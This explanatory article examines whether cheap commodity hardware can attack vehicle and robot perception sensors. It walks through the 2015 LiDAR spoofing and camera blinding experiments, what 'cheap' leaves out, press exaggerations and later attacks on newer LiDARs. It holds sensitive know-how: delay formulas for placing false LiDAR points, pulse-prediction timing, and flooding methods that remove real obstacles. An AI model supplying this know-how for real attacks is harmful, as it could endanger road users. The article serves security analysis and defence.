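# Cheap off-the-shelf hardware and attacks on machine perception

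## How sensors feed machine perception, and what it means for an attack to be cheap

Machine perception is the process by which a robot or an automated vehicle turns sensor output into a description of its surroundings, including where the road runs, what stands on it, and what is moving and how fast. The sensors include cameras, microphones, radar, ultrasonic parking sensors and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. All of them take in light, sound or radio waves from the open environment, so anyone nearby can send them signals too. In 2015 Jonathan Petit and colleagues interfered with a LiDAR and a camera using parts that cost less than 60 dollars. The low price has since been used to argue that makers of vehicles and robots must take into account attackers who have almost no money. Whether that follows depends on how the machine turns sensor measurements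 into movement, and on what is included when an attack is called "cheap".

### From a laser pulse to the brakes

Suppose a car has stopped 30 metres ahead of an automated vehicle. The vehicle's LiDAR fires a pulse of light, which bounces off the car and reaches a light detector about 200 nanoseconds after firing. Light travels 60 metres in that time, there and back, so the car is 30 metres away. The LiDAR repeats the measurement in many directions and outputs a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points, each with the strength of its echo.

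*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes how Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, then processed the lidar points. The software first used a detailed map to discard points off the road. It sorted the remaining points, out to 60 metres by default, into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarised each cell in eight numbers, such as the height of its highest point and the number of points in it. A neural network used these numbers to estimate, among other things, the probability that each cell belonged to an obstacle. The software then joined cells with a probability above 0.5 into clusters, dropped clusters for which the network's confidence score was too low, and drew a box around each of the rest.

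The stopped car is now represented by a box, but a single box doesn't show speed. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames to work out how each object is moving. A prediction module uses that motion to estimate where each object will go, a planning module decides whether to stop, yield or change lanes, and a control module turns the decision into steering and braking. The track for the car 30 metres ahead has a speed of zero and lies in the vehicle's own lane, so the vehicle brakes.

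A neural network processes each camera image and returns boxes around the objects it detects, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Many vehicles then use sensor fusion, which combines information from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. They either merge the data before detection or compare the objects that each sensor's software has found.

Each module relies on the correctness of the one before it, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of 48 studies. An error at the sensor can therefore reach the brakes, but filters, thresholds and second sensors can also stop it on the way. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in a different survey also titled *SoK*, stress that an attack that succeeds against one component may still not harm the system as a whole. Their analysis assumes the modular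 design described here and leaves out end-to-end driving, in which one neural network replaces most of the separate steps.

An attacker who cannot log in to the vehicle's computer can still interfere with this chain in several ways. He can change the scene, for instance by putting a sticker on a traffic sign. He can add energy of the kind the sensor measures, such as laser light for a LiDAR. Or he can use energy that the sensor should not respond to but does. Sound at the right pitch shakes the tiny moving parts of a gyroscope, and radio waves induce voltages in the wires behind a sensor. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, call this last group "out-of-band" attacks. In all these cases the software runs as intended, but on false data. Research has concentrated on attacks at the input, which account for 41 of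 the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed.

### Why a reading carries no proof of origin

Reflected light has no equivalent of the cryptographic signature that lets a computer check who sent a message. A light detector turns any light of a suitable wavelength into current, whatever its source. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen explain that cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital components, but it does not protect the measurement itself or the analog wiring before digitisation. Encrypting the cable between a LiDAR and its computer would therefore not stop an attacker from using light to create a false point cloud. *Sensor Security* (2022) concludes that the controller receiving the signal cannot authenticate it but has to act on it anyway.

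How an attacker exploits this depends on whether the sensor is active or passive. Active sensors, such as LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic sensors, emit energy and measure the response. Passive sensors, such as cameras and microphones, only receive. A LiDAR calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, so a false pulse must arrive while the sensor is detecting echoes, and its delay sets the distance at which the false point appears. Placing points at will therefore requires a synchronised attack, in which the attacker detects the LiDAR's own pulses and uses them to time the false ones to its measuring cycle. A camera emits no signal to follow or imitate, and it registers any light that reaches its image chip during an exposure. This makes crude interference easier, but doesn't necessarily make it easier to produce a convincing false object.

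Defenders can also use an active sensor's emissions to detect attacks. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe a method, proposed by Shoukry and colleagues in 2015, in which the sensor stops emitting for a moment. If a signal still arrives, somebody else is sending it. The attacker cannot stop quickly enough, because his equipment needs time to react. Other researchers objected that the check would require very fast sampling and a lot of computation. For passive sensors, Zhang and Rasmussen (not the Zhang of the survey above) suggested switching the sensor itself on and off in a secret pattern. An attacker who has to guess a pattern of *n* bits succeeds with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, or 1 in 1,024 for ten bits. This method detects radio waves in the wiring, because they leave a trace while the sensor is off. It would not detect a false light in front of a lens, because a sensor that is off registers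 no light. Sensors ordinarily have no proof that a signal is genuine, but they can be designed to check. Some newer LiDARs, for example, vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern.

### Kinds of attack, and the attacker behind them

Blinding means overloading a sensor so that it reports little or nothing useful. A strong lamp aimed at a camera, for example, turns the picture white. Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it accepts as a real measurement, as when a phone's microphone picks up a command sent as ultrasound, which people can't hear, and the phone carries it out. Spoofing is usually harder, since the signal must have the right form as well as enough strength. *SoK*, a survey of analog sensor security by Yan, Shin and colleagues, describes the same gradation, from interference that causes faults to interference that influences or even controls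 a sensor's output.

An injection attack is spoofing that makes an object appear where there is none, as when false LiDAR points form a car on an empty lane. A removal attack makes a real object disappear from the data, as when the points on a pedestrian vanish. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) proposes shifting the points on an object to places outside its outline, so that too few remain for the detector to find it. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that produces strong false echoes that seem to come from closer than the LiDAR's minimum range. The LiDAR normally keeps only the strongest echo in each direction, so it drops the real echo, keeps the false one, and then discards that as too near.

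Terminology varies between papers. Khan and colleagues refer to "appearing" and "hiding" attacks, and Giechaskiel and Rasmussen use "injection" for any hostile signal that alters a reading.

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, which none of these terms does. It describes the attackers a system must withstand, with their means, knowledge, access and aims. For a delivery robot, it might describe a passer-by with a laser pointer who knows nothing about the software and wants the robot to stop. Published threat models can be quite exact; for example, *Object Removal Attacks* assumes a device within the LiDAR's line of sight that can place at most 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees.

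The most generous assumptions in threat models are often about what the attacker knows. In a white-box model the attacker knows the perception software completely, in a grey-box model partly, and in a black-box model not at all. Cao and colleagues assumed white-box access and argued that an attacker could reverse-engineer the software with additional effort. That may be true, but the effort is then part of what the attack requires. According to Khan and colleagues, black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while work on LiDAR and radar relies on white-box assumptions. An attack on a LiDAR can therefore use cheap parts and still require information that is hard to get.

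### What "cheap" counts

Claims that an attack is cheap are usually based on its use of commodity hardware, which means components that anyone can buy without a licence, a special order or a trade account. The parts price is what the components of the finished attack device cost. This figure appears in headlines, but it is the narrowest of the available measures of cost.

The price given for an attack often leaves out bench equipment, the laboratory instruments that researchers use to develop or run it. The LiDAR setup of Cao and colleagues combined a few small optical and electronic components with a laboratory function generator, which controlled the delay of the false pulses. In *You Can't See Me*, an oscilloscope helped synchronize the attack with the sensor. In both cases the instrument was part of the working attack, so a price for the laser and light detector alone would be correct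 for those parts but would not cover everything the attack needs to work.

Development cost is the money, time and skill needed to make an attack work the first time. Replication cost is the money, time and skill needed to repeat it once someone has published it. The two can differ greatly. In an invented example, three engineers spend five months on a device that blinds a certain sensor. Their labour costs 8,000 dollars per person per month, or 120,000 dollars in total. They borrow instruments worth 6,000 dollars, and the finished device contains 50 dollars' worth of parts. If they publish everything, including the control software, a competent hobbyist might repeat the attack with the same 50 dollars' worth of parts, a second-hand instrument for 400 dollars and two free weekends. If they publish only a description and a video, the parts still cost 50 dollars, but the hobbyist has to redo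 some of the five months' work.

The real attack by Cao and colleagues also depended on expertise in machine learning, which a parts list would not show. They first reproduced a published spoofing method and tried various patterns, angles and shapes. None produced an obstacle in Apollo, possibly because the false points covered only about 8 degrees horizontally. They then used mathematical optimisation to search for arrangements of points that the neural network would classify as an obstacle. Their first search succeeded in 30 percent of cases on average, and a better algorithm raised that to about 75 percent.

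Attacks can also be hard to replicate. In their survey, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen found that papers on out-of-band attacks often left out experimental details. They had to look up the power of some devices in data sheets, and many papers did not say how long an attack lasted. Some attacks on motion sensors worked for only a couple of seconds before the signal drifted out of step and the attacker had to retune it. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen expect these problems to grow when an attacker replaces good instruments with low-end commodity hardware, whose clocks may be less accurate. Two sensors of the same model can also differ enough to affect the results.

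A low price can also be misleading when an attack works only at short range. Many of the experiments in that survey worked over a few centimetres. The researchers tended to assume that more power would extend the range, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen doubt it. One group estimated that a 1-watt radio source with a directional antenna could affect equipment 50 metres away. Another estimated that sending false voice commands to a phone 4 metres away would take 200 watts. The targets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason not to extrapolate from bench tests to attacks on a street.

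Money only partly removes some other barriers, such as the need for skill. Khan and colleagues observe that attacks on several sensors at once draw on signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering, and that most research groups specialise in one or two of these. Attackers also rarely know the target vehicle's exact sensors, algorithms or current state, as Zhang and colleagues note, and weather and lighting add to the uncertainty. Optical attacks also need a line of sight to the sensor, which is often moving, for as long as the effect has to last.

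The risk of being caught depends partly on the attacker's equipment and position. Cao and colleagues consider laser attacks stealthy because the light is invisible and the device is small. But the vehicle's cameras can usually record anyone who can see the sensor. The risk also differs between a printed sticker, which an attacker can leave behind, and a laser, which somebody must keep on target. Security engineers in the car industry combine several such factors into an attack feasibility rating, which grades how easily an attack can succeed.

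### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms, the argument from cheap hardware runs as follows.

1. The parts needed to interfere with the sensors of vehicles and robots are commodity hardware, and the parts price is in the tens of dollars.
2. These parts suffice. A person who has them can blind or spoof a working sensor outside the laboratory, and the replication cost stays low even after counting bench equipment, skill and time.
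3. Newer sensors still yield to such devices, and not only the models on which researchers first tried them.
4. A false reading can pass through detection, tracking and planning and become dangerous behaviour.
5. Someone with little money would actually carry out such an attack.
6. Therefore, threat models for vehicles and robots must include attackers with little money.

The first five steps are factual claims, and each could be true of one sensor and false of another. The sixth is a recommendation. It also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that designers should protect against an attack once it is affordable, dangerous and likely enough, even if the protection costs much more than 50 dollars.

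## The 2015 attack on a LiDAR and a camera with parts under 60 dollars

Jonathan Petit, Bas Stottelaar, Michael Feiri and Frank Kargl tested how much a poorly funded attacker could do to the sensors of an automated vehicle. They used cheap parts to attack two automotive products, a LiDAR from the German manufacturer Ibeo and a camera from Mobileye. Most of the experiments took place at the University of Twente in the Netherlands in the second half of 2014, according to *Blackhat Europe 2015* (2015), SC Magazine's report on Petit's talk about them in Amsterdam. The attacks made the LiDAR register walls that did not exist and kept the camera from detecting a car ahead.

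### The attacker and the two sensors

Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, assumed an attacker with little money and time. He knows what each sensor is for but not how it works inside, and he lacks the resources to reverse-engineer it. He stays outside the vehicle and wants to leave no trace. He aims to cause a crash, make the car pull over, or just disrupt traffic. The researchers pictured him driving close to the target or hiding equipment at the roadside. They also considered a dishonest mechanic who is briefly alone with the car.

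They then accepted the same limits and used only commodity hardware costing less than 60 dollars. The low price was therefore a condition of the experiment, which tested what such parts could achieve.

The law influenced the choice of targets. Radar, tyre-pressure sensors and satellite navigation use licensed radio frequencies, so the team would have needed a licence to attack them in the Netherlands. Other researchers had already attacked tyre-pressure sensors and satellite navigation.

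The camera, a Mobileye C2-270, sits behind the windscreen and warns the driver of pedestrians, lane departures and vehicles that are too close. The LiDAR, an ibeo LUX 3, scans an angle of up to 110 degrees in four flat layers and has a range of up to 200 metres, depending on the weather. It reports up to three echoes for each pulse. Built-in software groups the points into objects, labels them as cars, trucks, pedestrians and so on, and tracks up to 65 at once.

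### False echoes in the LiDAR

As a formula, the distance *d* that a LiDAR calculates from an echo's travel time *t* is:

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, so one nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 centimetres of distance. An echo from 200 metres away takes 1.33 microseconds, so the LUX 3 has to accept incoming light for at least that long after each pulse. A false pulse that arrives between the end of this window and the next pulse has no effect.

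The simpler of the two published LiDAR attacks was the relay attack, in which a photodetector picked up the LiDAR's pulse and a laser immediately sent out another. The only real object in front of the LiDAR was a wall one metre away, but during the attack the LiDAR also reported objects at 20 and 50 metres. The attack worked even with the equipment behind the LiDAR, because some of the reflected light travelled back past the sensor. Evidently the LUX 3 did not mark its pulses in a way that distinguished their echoes from other pulses.

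For the spoofing attack, Petit and colleagues added two laboratory pulse generators, which controlled the laser's delay and the number of pulses it sent. They made a copy of the real wall appear at about 50 metres and could move it closer or farther away by changing the delay. By sending several pulses in a row, they produced walls at 40, 50 and 70 metres.

*Illusion and Dazzle* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for the delay that such an attack needs. An attacker at distance *s* who wants the false object at distance *l* has to wait 2(*l* − *s*)/*c* before replying. For an attacker one metre away and a wall at 50 metres, that is 327 nanoseconds. The delay cannot be negative, so an attacker who answers each pulse as it arrives can only create objects farther away than he is. Shin and colleagues considered this a critical weakness, because the attacker would be a more urgent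 obstacle for the car than anything he had faked. They later overcame the restriction on a different LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-16.

The false walls also appeared behind the real one, where a LiDAR would not normally detect anything. The LUX 3 reported them because it keeps several echoes per pulse, which helps it detect objects in bad weather. The real wall produced the first echo and the attack supplied the second and third. In Robohub's *Tricking LIDAR and robocars* (2015), Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars who had seen Petit present the work, pointed out that the Velodyne LiDAR used by many development teams reported only one echo. A LiDAR that kept only the first echo would have discarded the false walls behind the real one.

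The equipment's own delay imposed another limit. Even in the relay attack, which added no deliberate delay, the closest false object was 20 metres away. Petit and colleagues attribute this to a 64-nanosecond delay from the cables and circuits, "corresponding to the 20 meters". Light does travel about 20 metres in 64 nanoseconds, but the distance formula halves the path to account for the round trip, so the delay corresponds to only 9.6 metres. If the equipment stood one metre from the LiDAR, an object at 20 metres would need a delay of about 127 nanoseconds. Either the equipment added a second delay of about the same size, or one of the published figures is wrong. Any such error would affect the explanation but not the observation, since the LiDAR itself measured the object at 20 metres.

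With the pulse generators connected, the closest false wall was at about 40 metres. A car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour covers that distance in 1.1 seconds, so the wall could still cause hard braking if the vehicle's software treated it as real.

### What the tracking software made of the walls

The LUX 3's own software treated the false walls as objects, labelling them "unknown big" and sometimes "car", but it could not track them. In one recording, the software gave one false wall three different object numbers in less than half a second. Each new number restarts the object's history, which a tracker needs to work out how the object is moving.

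The researchers also changed the delay so that the false objects suddenly reversed direction, and the software accepted this too. Petit and colleagues thought that such a jump might confuse the part of a vehicle that makes driving decisions. They also saw a danger in the software's limit of 65 objects, because an attacker who filled the list with false objects could cause it to leave out real ones, which is worse than making a car brake for nothing. Templeton reported in Robohub that the team had demonstrated such an overload, but he called the manufacturer's software fairly basic and noted that Google and most other developers did not use it.

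Petit included Ibeo's answers to some of this in the slides for his talk. *Self-Driving and Connected Cars* reports the company's statement that its current systems could handle 1,023 objects at once. Ibeo added that when a LiDAR supplied data to a vehicle's controls, a further step checked each tracked object before passing it on. The company was also preparing to vary the timing of its pulses unpredictably, which would turn a false wall into scattered noise. These are a manufacturer's claims about its own product, and the experiments did not test them. Petit nevertheless reached a cautious conclusion, telling his audience that fooling the LiDAR's raw data in a laboratory was possible, but that stable false objects at the level of vehicle control, in real driving, "could not be demonstrated".

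### Could a hobby computer do the timing?

Petit was more confident about the equipment when he spoke to the magazine IEEE Spectrum. In remarks quoted in Geo Week News' *How to Hack an Automotive LiDAR for $60*, he said an attacker would not need the pulse generator: "You can easily do it with a Raspberry Pi or an Arduino." Both are small, cheap circuit boards popular with hobbyists. The published experiments used neither, and the distance formula gives a reason to doubt that the boards could do everything the pulse generators did.

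Many Arduino boards have a microcontroller, a simple one-chip computer, that runs at 16 megahertz. It cannot time its actions more finely than one clock tick, which lasts 62.5 nanoseconds. One tick corresponds to 9.4 metres of LiDAR range, so the LUX 3's whole 200-metre range spans only 21 ticks.

The LiDAR's pulses also arrive at random moments relative to those ticks, so the microcontroller can take anywhere from almost no time to nearly a full tick to register one. Even with perfect software, this would scatter the false points over a depth of 9.4 metres, about twice the length of a car, and turn a flat wall of them into a cloud. In practice the software takes several ticks to respond, which adds delay and possibly more scatter.

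The laboratory equipment was far more precise. One of the two pulse generators in the experiment was an HP 8011A, and HP specifies that its pulse width varies by less than 0.1 percent of the setting plus 50 picoseconds. For a 300-nanosecond pulse, that limit is 0.35 nanoseconds, or about 5 centimetres of distance. Variation of this size would hardly show in the point cloud, since the LiDAR's distance resolution is 4 centimetres, according to Petit.

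Some effects don't need precise timing. Blinding a camera by switching on a light happens over tenths of a second. Creating noise in a LiDAR requires only that some pulses arrive within the window, and Templeton writes in Robohub that untimed pulses can hide a wall this way, although the result is obviously noise. The relay attack doesn't need a computer, since the photodetector triggers the laser directly. Coarse timing might also be enough to overload a tracker with false objects, if the software accepted scattered points as objects.

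A convincing car or wall would be harder to fake, and so would smooth movement. To simulate a stationary car that the target is approaching at 130 kilometres per hour, with a LiDAR that scans 25 times a second, the attacker would have to bring the false car 1.4 metres closer with each scan. With steps of 9.4 metres, the false car would stay at the same distance for six or seven scans and then jump, even without the scatter. The LUX 3's software had trouble following false walls even when laboratory instruments controlled the timing.

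Scattered points are also less likely to pass the filters described for Baidu Apollo. If Apollo's grid reaches 60 metres in every direction, each cell is about 23 centimetres wide. Points meant for the back of one car could be spread across 40 cells along the line of sight, with few in each.

Petit may still be right. A Raspberry Pi has a much faster clock than an Arduino, though it normally runs an operating system that makes its reaction time less predictable. He may also have meant that the board would only control a separate timing circuit. But "easily" is his estimate, and he published no test of it. The estimate is plausible for noise and relayed echoes and remains unproven for a controlled, solid-looking object.

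### Blinding the camera

The camera experiments needed less equipment. Petit and colleagues pointed various lights at the Mobileye from 50 centimetres to 2 metres away, in a dark room and a lit one, and measured the correlation between the brightness of the image before and after. A correlation near 1 meant the image had barely changed, and a value near 0 meant the light had changed it almost completely.

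The most effective light was a 5-milliwatt red laser pointer, which hid the checkerboard behind it and reduced the correlation to 0.15. The effect of LEDs depended heavily on the surrounding light. At 2 metres in the dark, a small panel of near-infrared LEDs, whose light people can't see, reduced the correlation to 0.07. At the same distance in a room lit to 250 lux, comparable to indoor lighting, the correlation was 0.99, so the panel had practically no effect. Daylight usually exceeds 10,000 lux, so the LEDs would presumably do even less outdoors on a bright day.

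The light reaching the camera from an LED panel falls with the square of the distance, so matching the effect of one panel at 2 metres would take 100 panels at 20 metres. A laser beam spreads much less, but it is hard to aim at the lens.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested how the camera reacts to a sudden change in brightness. Like most cameras, the Mobileye adjusts its exposure and sensitivity to the brightness of the scene, but this takes a moment. They put a black curtain behind the light source to make the camera as sensitive as possible, then switched the light on at full power. They defined "blinding time" as the time from the first drop in correlation to the first rise.

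| Light source | Visible to people | Blinding time |
|---|---|---|
| Red laser pointer, 5 mW | Yes | No recovery, at 50 or 100 cm |
| Panel of near-infrared LEDs | No | 1.33 to 6.00 s |
| Single near-infrared LED | No | 1.67 to 5.50 s (no time recorded in one of eight tests) |
| White LED | Yes | 0.37 to 1.67 s |
| Ultraviolet LED | Yes | 0.63 to 0.97 s (no time recorded in five of eight tests) |

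In the one test that Petit and colleagues describe in detail, the near-infrared panel blinded the camera for 5.3 seconds. The panel was on for about five of those seconds, and the image recovered 0.3 seconds after it went off, so an attacker could not expect a brief flash to blind the camera for five seconds. A car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour covers about 190 metres in 5.3 seconds, but only 11 metres in the 0.3 seconds of recovery. For the other tests, the researchers do not separate the time with the light on from the recovery afterwards. The reported times show how long a camera was disturbed under particular conditions.

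The researchers write that the camera did not recover from the laser beam, and they list the blinding time as infinite. This most likely means that the camera's automatic controls could not compensate while the laser was on. The researchers do not report permanent damage to the camera, and they assumed an attacker who wanted to avoid damaging anything.

*Practical cyber-attacks on autonomous vehicles* (Stottelaar, 2015), the thesis on the same experiments, reports that the camera was sensitive to cheap near-infrared sources but that they could not blind it, whereas a cheap, low-power visible laser could. The later paper goes further and describes the image as "almost fully blinded" by the infrared panel, but this was at 50 centimetres, in the dark and in front of a black curtain.

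Petit and colleagues also tested whether the laser affected the camera's ability to detect vehicles. They placed an iPad in front of the Mobileye and played footage from a dashboard camera, while a simulator told the device that the car was travelling at 130 kilometres per hour. The Mobileye normally detected the vehicle ahead, but its display went blank when they turned on the laser pointer. This test showed that a cheap light could make the product fail, which the brightness measurements alone did not show. However, the C2-270 does not drive the car, so the failure was a missing warning to the driver. The camera was also stationary, so nobody had to keep the laser on a moving target.

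### What the 60 dollars paid for

Petit's slides list prices for two components of the LiDAR attack, a laser at 43.25 dollars and a photodetector at 0.65 dollars. Together they cost 43.90 dollars, which leaves about 16 dollars of the 60-dollar limit for everything else.

Under 60 dollars is a fair parts price for the relay attack, because the photodetector and laser relayed the signal. An oscilloscope was connected only to display it. The figure is also fair for the camera attack, since a laser pointer or a few LEDs were enough.

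The spoofing attack created false walls at chosen distances with a setup that included two pulse generators, one from HP and one from Philips, and an oscilloscope used to make the false signal resemble the real one. The dealer ValueTronics lists the HP model at up to 420 dollars (*8011A Agilent Pulse Generator Used*) and the Philips model at up to 412.50 dollars (*PM5715 Philips Pulse Generator Used*). At those prices, the equipment for the spoofing attack comes to 876 dollars without the oscilloscope, more than fourteen times the advertised limit.

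A university laboratory usually owns such instruments already, so the team may have spent nothing on them. An attacker at home would have to buy, borrow or replace them, which is why Petit's remark about the Arduino matters for the price. The spoofing attack costs about 60 dollars in parts only if a cheap board can take over the timing. Otherwise, 60 dollars buys false echoes but no control over where they appear.

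Developing the attack cost even more. Four researchers worked on the project, and Stottelaar wrote a thesis about it. Ibeo and V-Tron gave them access to the equipment they tested. Someone without such help would need a sensor to practise on, and the spinning LiDARs on self-driving cars could cost more than 10,000 dollars each, according to Business Insider's *Self-driving cars are prone to hacks*. Anyone repeating the published attack still has to make it work with their own components, and possibly on a LiDAR other than the LUX 3.

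### From a laboratory wall to 330 feet

Most readers learned about the experiments from the press, which covered them in September 2015, two months before the talk in Amsterdam. Engadget's *Self-driving cars can be fooled by fake signals* (2015) reported that Petit had created false objects from as far as 330 feet (100 metres) away, and that an attacker did not need good aim. TechSpot gave the same range and reported that the research paper described a system built with parts such as a Raspberry Pi or an Arduino.

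The paper supports neither claim. Petit and colleagues write that they did not do range tests on the LiDAR. They ran all their experiments indoors, with the real wall one metre from the sensor. The press figure may come from their mention of 100 metres as the range of the laser by itself.

To carry out a synchronised attack from 100 metres, an attacker has to detect the LiDAR's pulses at that distance as well as send light back. The LiDAR sends its pulses in slightly different directions, so the gaps between them widen with distance. Petit and colleagues put the gap at 1.47 metres at a distance of 100 metres, although the LiDAR's stated step of 0.5 degrees would give 0.87 metres. Their photodetector had an opening of 5 millimetres, so most pulses would probably miss it. They conclude that an attacker at that distance would need several photodetectors, which would increase the cost.

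The statement about aim is also only half right, because it holds for the LiDAR but not for the camera. The light from the laser used against the LiDAR spreads over 9 degrees, which covers a width of almost 16 metres at a distance of 100 metres, so the attacker could point it roughly at the car. For the camera, the researchers describe aim as the main problem. The red laser's beam was 1.5 millimetres wide at 50 centimetres, and the camera's lens was about 5 millimetres wide. They suggest that an attacker could use automatic tracking to keep the beam on a moving vehicle, but they did not build or price such a system.

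ITS International reported that the system could place obstacles anywhere from 20 to 350 metres from the LiDAR. The lower figure agrees with the relay test, but the upper one exceeds the LUX 3's maximum range of 200 metres. An echo from 350 metres would arrive after 2.33 microseconds, one microsecond after the end of the window that Petit and colleagues calculated.

Business Insider later simplified the story, writing that Petit had needed "just $43 and a laser pointer" to defeat the LiDARs on self-driving cars. The $43 was the price of the laser used against the LiDAR, and the laser pointer was used against the camera. The article leaves out the pulse generators, but it does include Petit's caveat that self-driving cars have several cameras and other sensors to fall back on.

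Templeton tried to correct some of these impressions in Robohub. He considered the attack real but not very frightening, since it required precise knowledge of the LiDAR's timing and throwing a ball onto the road would be an easier way to make a self-driving car brake. His account differs from the publication, though. He described false objects in front of a real wall, made by bouncing laser pulses off it, while in the published experiments the false walls appear behind the real one. He also recalled that the team had not carried out an attack with a laser aimed straight at the LiDAR.

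Petit and colleagues expected similar results outdoors, but acknowledged that attacks on moving vehicles would be harder and might require more hardware. A roadside attacker would have to synchronise with the LiDAR's pulses in the short time a car takes to pass. They listed outdoor tests on moving vehicles first among their future work, followed by gaining access to a complete automated driving system to see how it would react.

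## Whether cheap parts still work against newer LiDARs

Petit and colleagues attacked a single LiDAR model in a laboratory. By 2025 other researchers had tried similar attacks on at least eleven more models, in one case on a car passing at 60 kilometres per hour. Newer LiDARs vary the timing or form of their pulses, which prevents an attacker from placing a false object exactly where he wants it. But an attacker can still make real objects disappear from the data of many of these LiDARs by flooding them with laser pulses. The laser stayed cheap, but keeping it aimed at a moving car also required an infrared camera, a precision motor and purpose-built tracking software.

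### Answering a pulse before it arrives

In 2017, Shin and colleagues made false points appear closer to the LiDAR than the attacker was by predicting when it would fire its pulses. They attacked the Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning LiDAR that fires 16 lasers in a fixed order and at fixed intervals. An attacker who detects one pulse can therefore work out when later ones will fire and send a false return before the next pulse reaches him.

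Leaving aside the delay in the attacker's own equipment, the time *w* that he has to wait after detecting a pulse is:

*w* = *n* × *T* + 2(*l* − *s*) / *c*

Here *T* is the interval between the LiDAR's pulses, and *n* is the number of pulses the attacker looks ahead. The second term is the delay formula from the previous section, with the attacker at distance *s* and the false point at distance *l*. Suppose the attacker stands 12 metres away and wants a point at 6 metres. The second term is then minus 40 nanoseconds, so he would have to fire 40 nanoseconds before detecting the pulse he is answering. He can instead aim at the following pulse (*n* = 1) by waiting one interval minus 40 nanoseconds after the pulse he has detected. Shin and colleagues placed false points between the LiDAR and their equipment, which was 12 metres away.

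The delay sets only the distance of a point. Its direction depends on which pulse the attacker responds to, because the LiDAR turns as it fires and assigns each echo to the direction of its latest pulse. To draw a shape, the attacker must respond to many pulses in a row, each with its own delay, and know in advance the direction of each pulse. Synchronised attacks are therefore white-box attacks on the LiDAR, even when the attacker knows nothing about the driving software.

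A LiDAR's pulse timing is not especially secret. Shin and colleagues estimated the VLP-16's pulse interval from its specifications and then measured it exactly. They also point out that carmakers put identical sensors in large numbers of vehicles, so an attacker can buy the same model and study it at home. The price of that LiDAR is then part of the cost of developing the attack.

### From ten points to a whole car

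Shin and colleagues never produced more than ten false points, however many pulses they sent, because the VLP-16's detector accepts light only from a narrow angle around the direction it faces, about 2 degrees for their laser. They argued that even ten points could be dangerous, since 2 degrees at 55 metres covers 1.9 metres, nearly the width of a car. Ten points would be dangerous if the vehicle braked for any echo, but detection software usually requires more. A real car close ahead returns about 2,000 points across 15 degrees.

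Researchers at first compensated for the small number of points they could place by exploiting weaknesses in the software. In 2019, Cao and colleagues placed about 60 points in arrangements optimised to fool Apollo. A year later, another group placed 200, which became the standard assumption in threat models.

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) used an improved device to inject between 6,131 and 7,950 points into the data of a VLP-16, over more than 80 degrees and from distances of 2 to 10 metres. They could draw letters, a person and a car. Individual points missed their intended positions by about 10 centimetres, and the whole shape jumped back and forth by about 35 centimetres between frames, but this was accurate enough to produce a recognisable vehicle. Some software defences had relied on attackers being unable to produce so many points.

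Sato and colleagues attribute the increase to optics that stop the beam from spreading and to more precise timing, for which they used a more capable function generator than previous groups. The laser had not limited the earlier teams. Sato and colleagues also published their hardware designs, which most recent teams had not done. This makes the attack cheaper to replicate, but it still requires the function generator.

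### Making real objects disappear

Hiding an object takes less precision than faking one, because the exact position of the points doesn't matter. Shin and colleagues used continuous laser light to do this. A laser module that cost about 40 dollars scattered random points over a sector of the VLP-16's view. A stronger one, at about 350 dollars, blinded the LiDAR completely in one direction, hiding a metal plate about 40 centimetres wide. When they shone the strong laser at the LiDAR's curved glass from the side, false points appeared in a direction where there was no laser, probably because the glass bent or reflected the light. The method is simple, but it needs a continuous high-power laser.

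*You Can't See Me* describes the more selective removal attack of 2023, which replaces real echoes with false ones that the system discards as too close. The attack still has to follow the LiDAR's timing, but the false points can lie anywhere below the minimum range, which depends partly on the software. For the VLP-16, the manufacturer recommends a minimum of 100 centimetres, Baidu Apollo discards points closer than 90 centimetres, and a widely used driver program discards those closer than 40.

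The researchers could affect a horizontal angle of 45 degrees. At a distance *d*, an angle θ hides a strip 2*d* × sin(θ/2) wide. At 10 metres, that is 7.7 metres, more than enough to hide a pedestrian or a car. They also tracked a vehicle moving at 5 kilometres per hour, about walking pace, and removed 90 percent of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7 percent.

### Nine LiDARs, and one that takes orders

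Nearly all of this work used the VLP-16, which dates from 2016. To find out whether the results applied more widely, Sato and colleagues attacked three first-generation Velodyne LiDARs and six newer designs from other manufacturers. They obtained full measurements for seven of the nine.

Where a synchronised attack was impossible, the researchers sent unsynchronised pulses at a higher rate than the LiDAR's own measurements. At least one false pulse then arrives during almost every measurement, and if it is stronger than the real echo, the LiDAR records it instead. The attacker doesn't know when the LiDAR fired, so the recorded distance is random. The points that belonged to a car end up scattered along the line of sight or outside the LiDAR's range, so the car's shape is lost. The table shows how many false points were injected and how many real points the unsynchronised pulses removed.

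| LiDAR | Feature that hinders an attacker | False points injected | Real points removed | Share removed in the affected angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 | 78% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 | 72% |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | 19,200 | 80% |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 | 25% |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | 206,000 | 91% |
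| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing, rare wavelength | 28 | 28 | 44% |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 | 2% |

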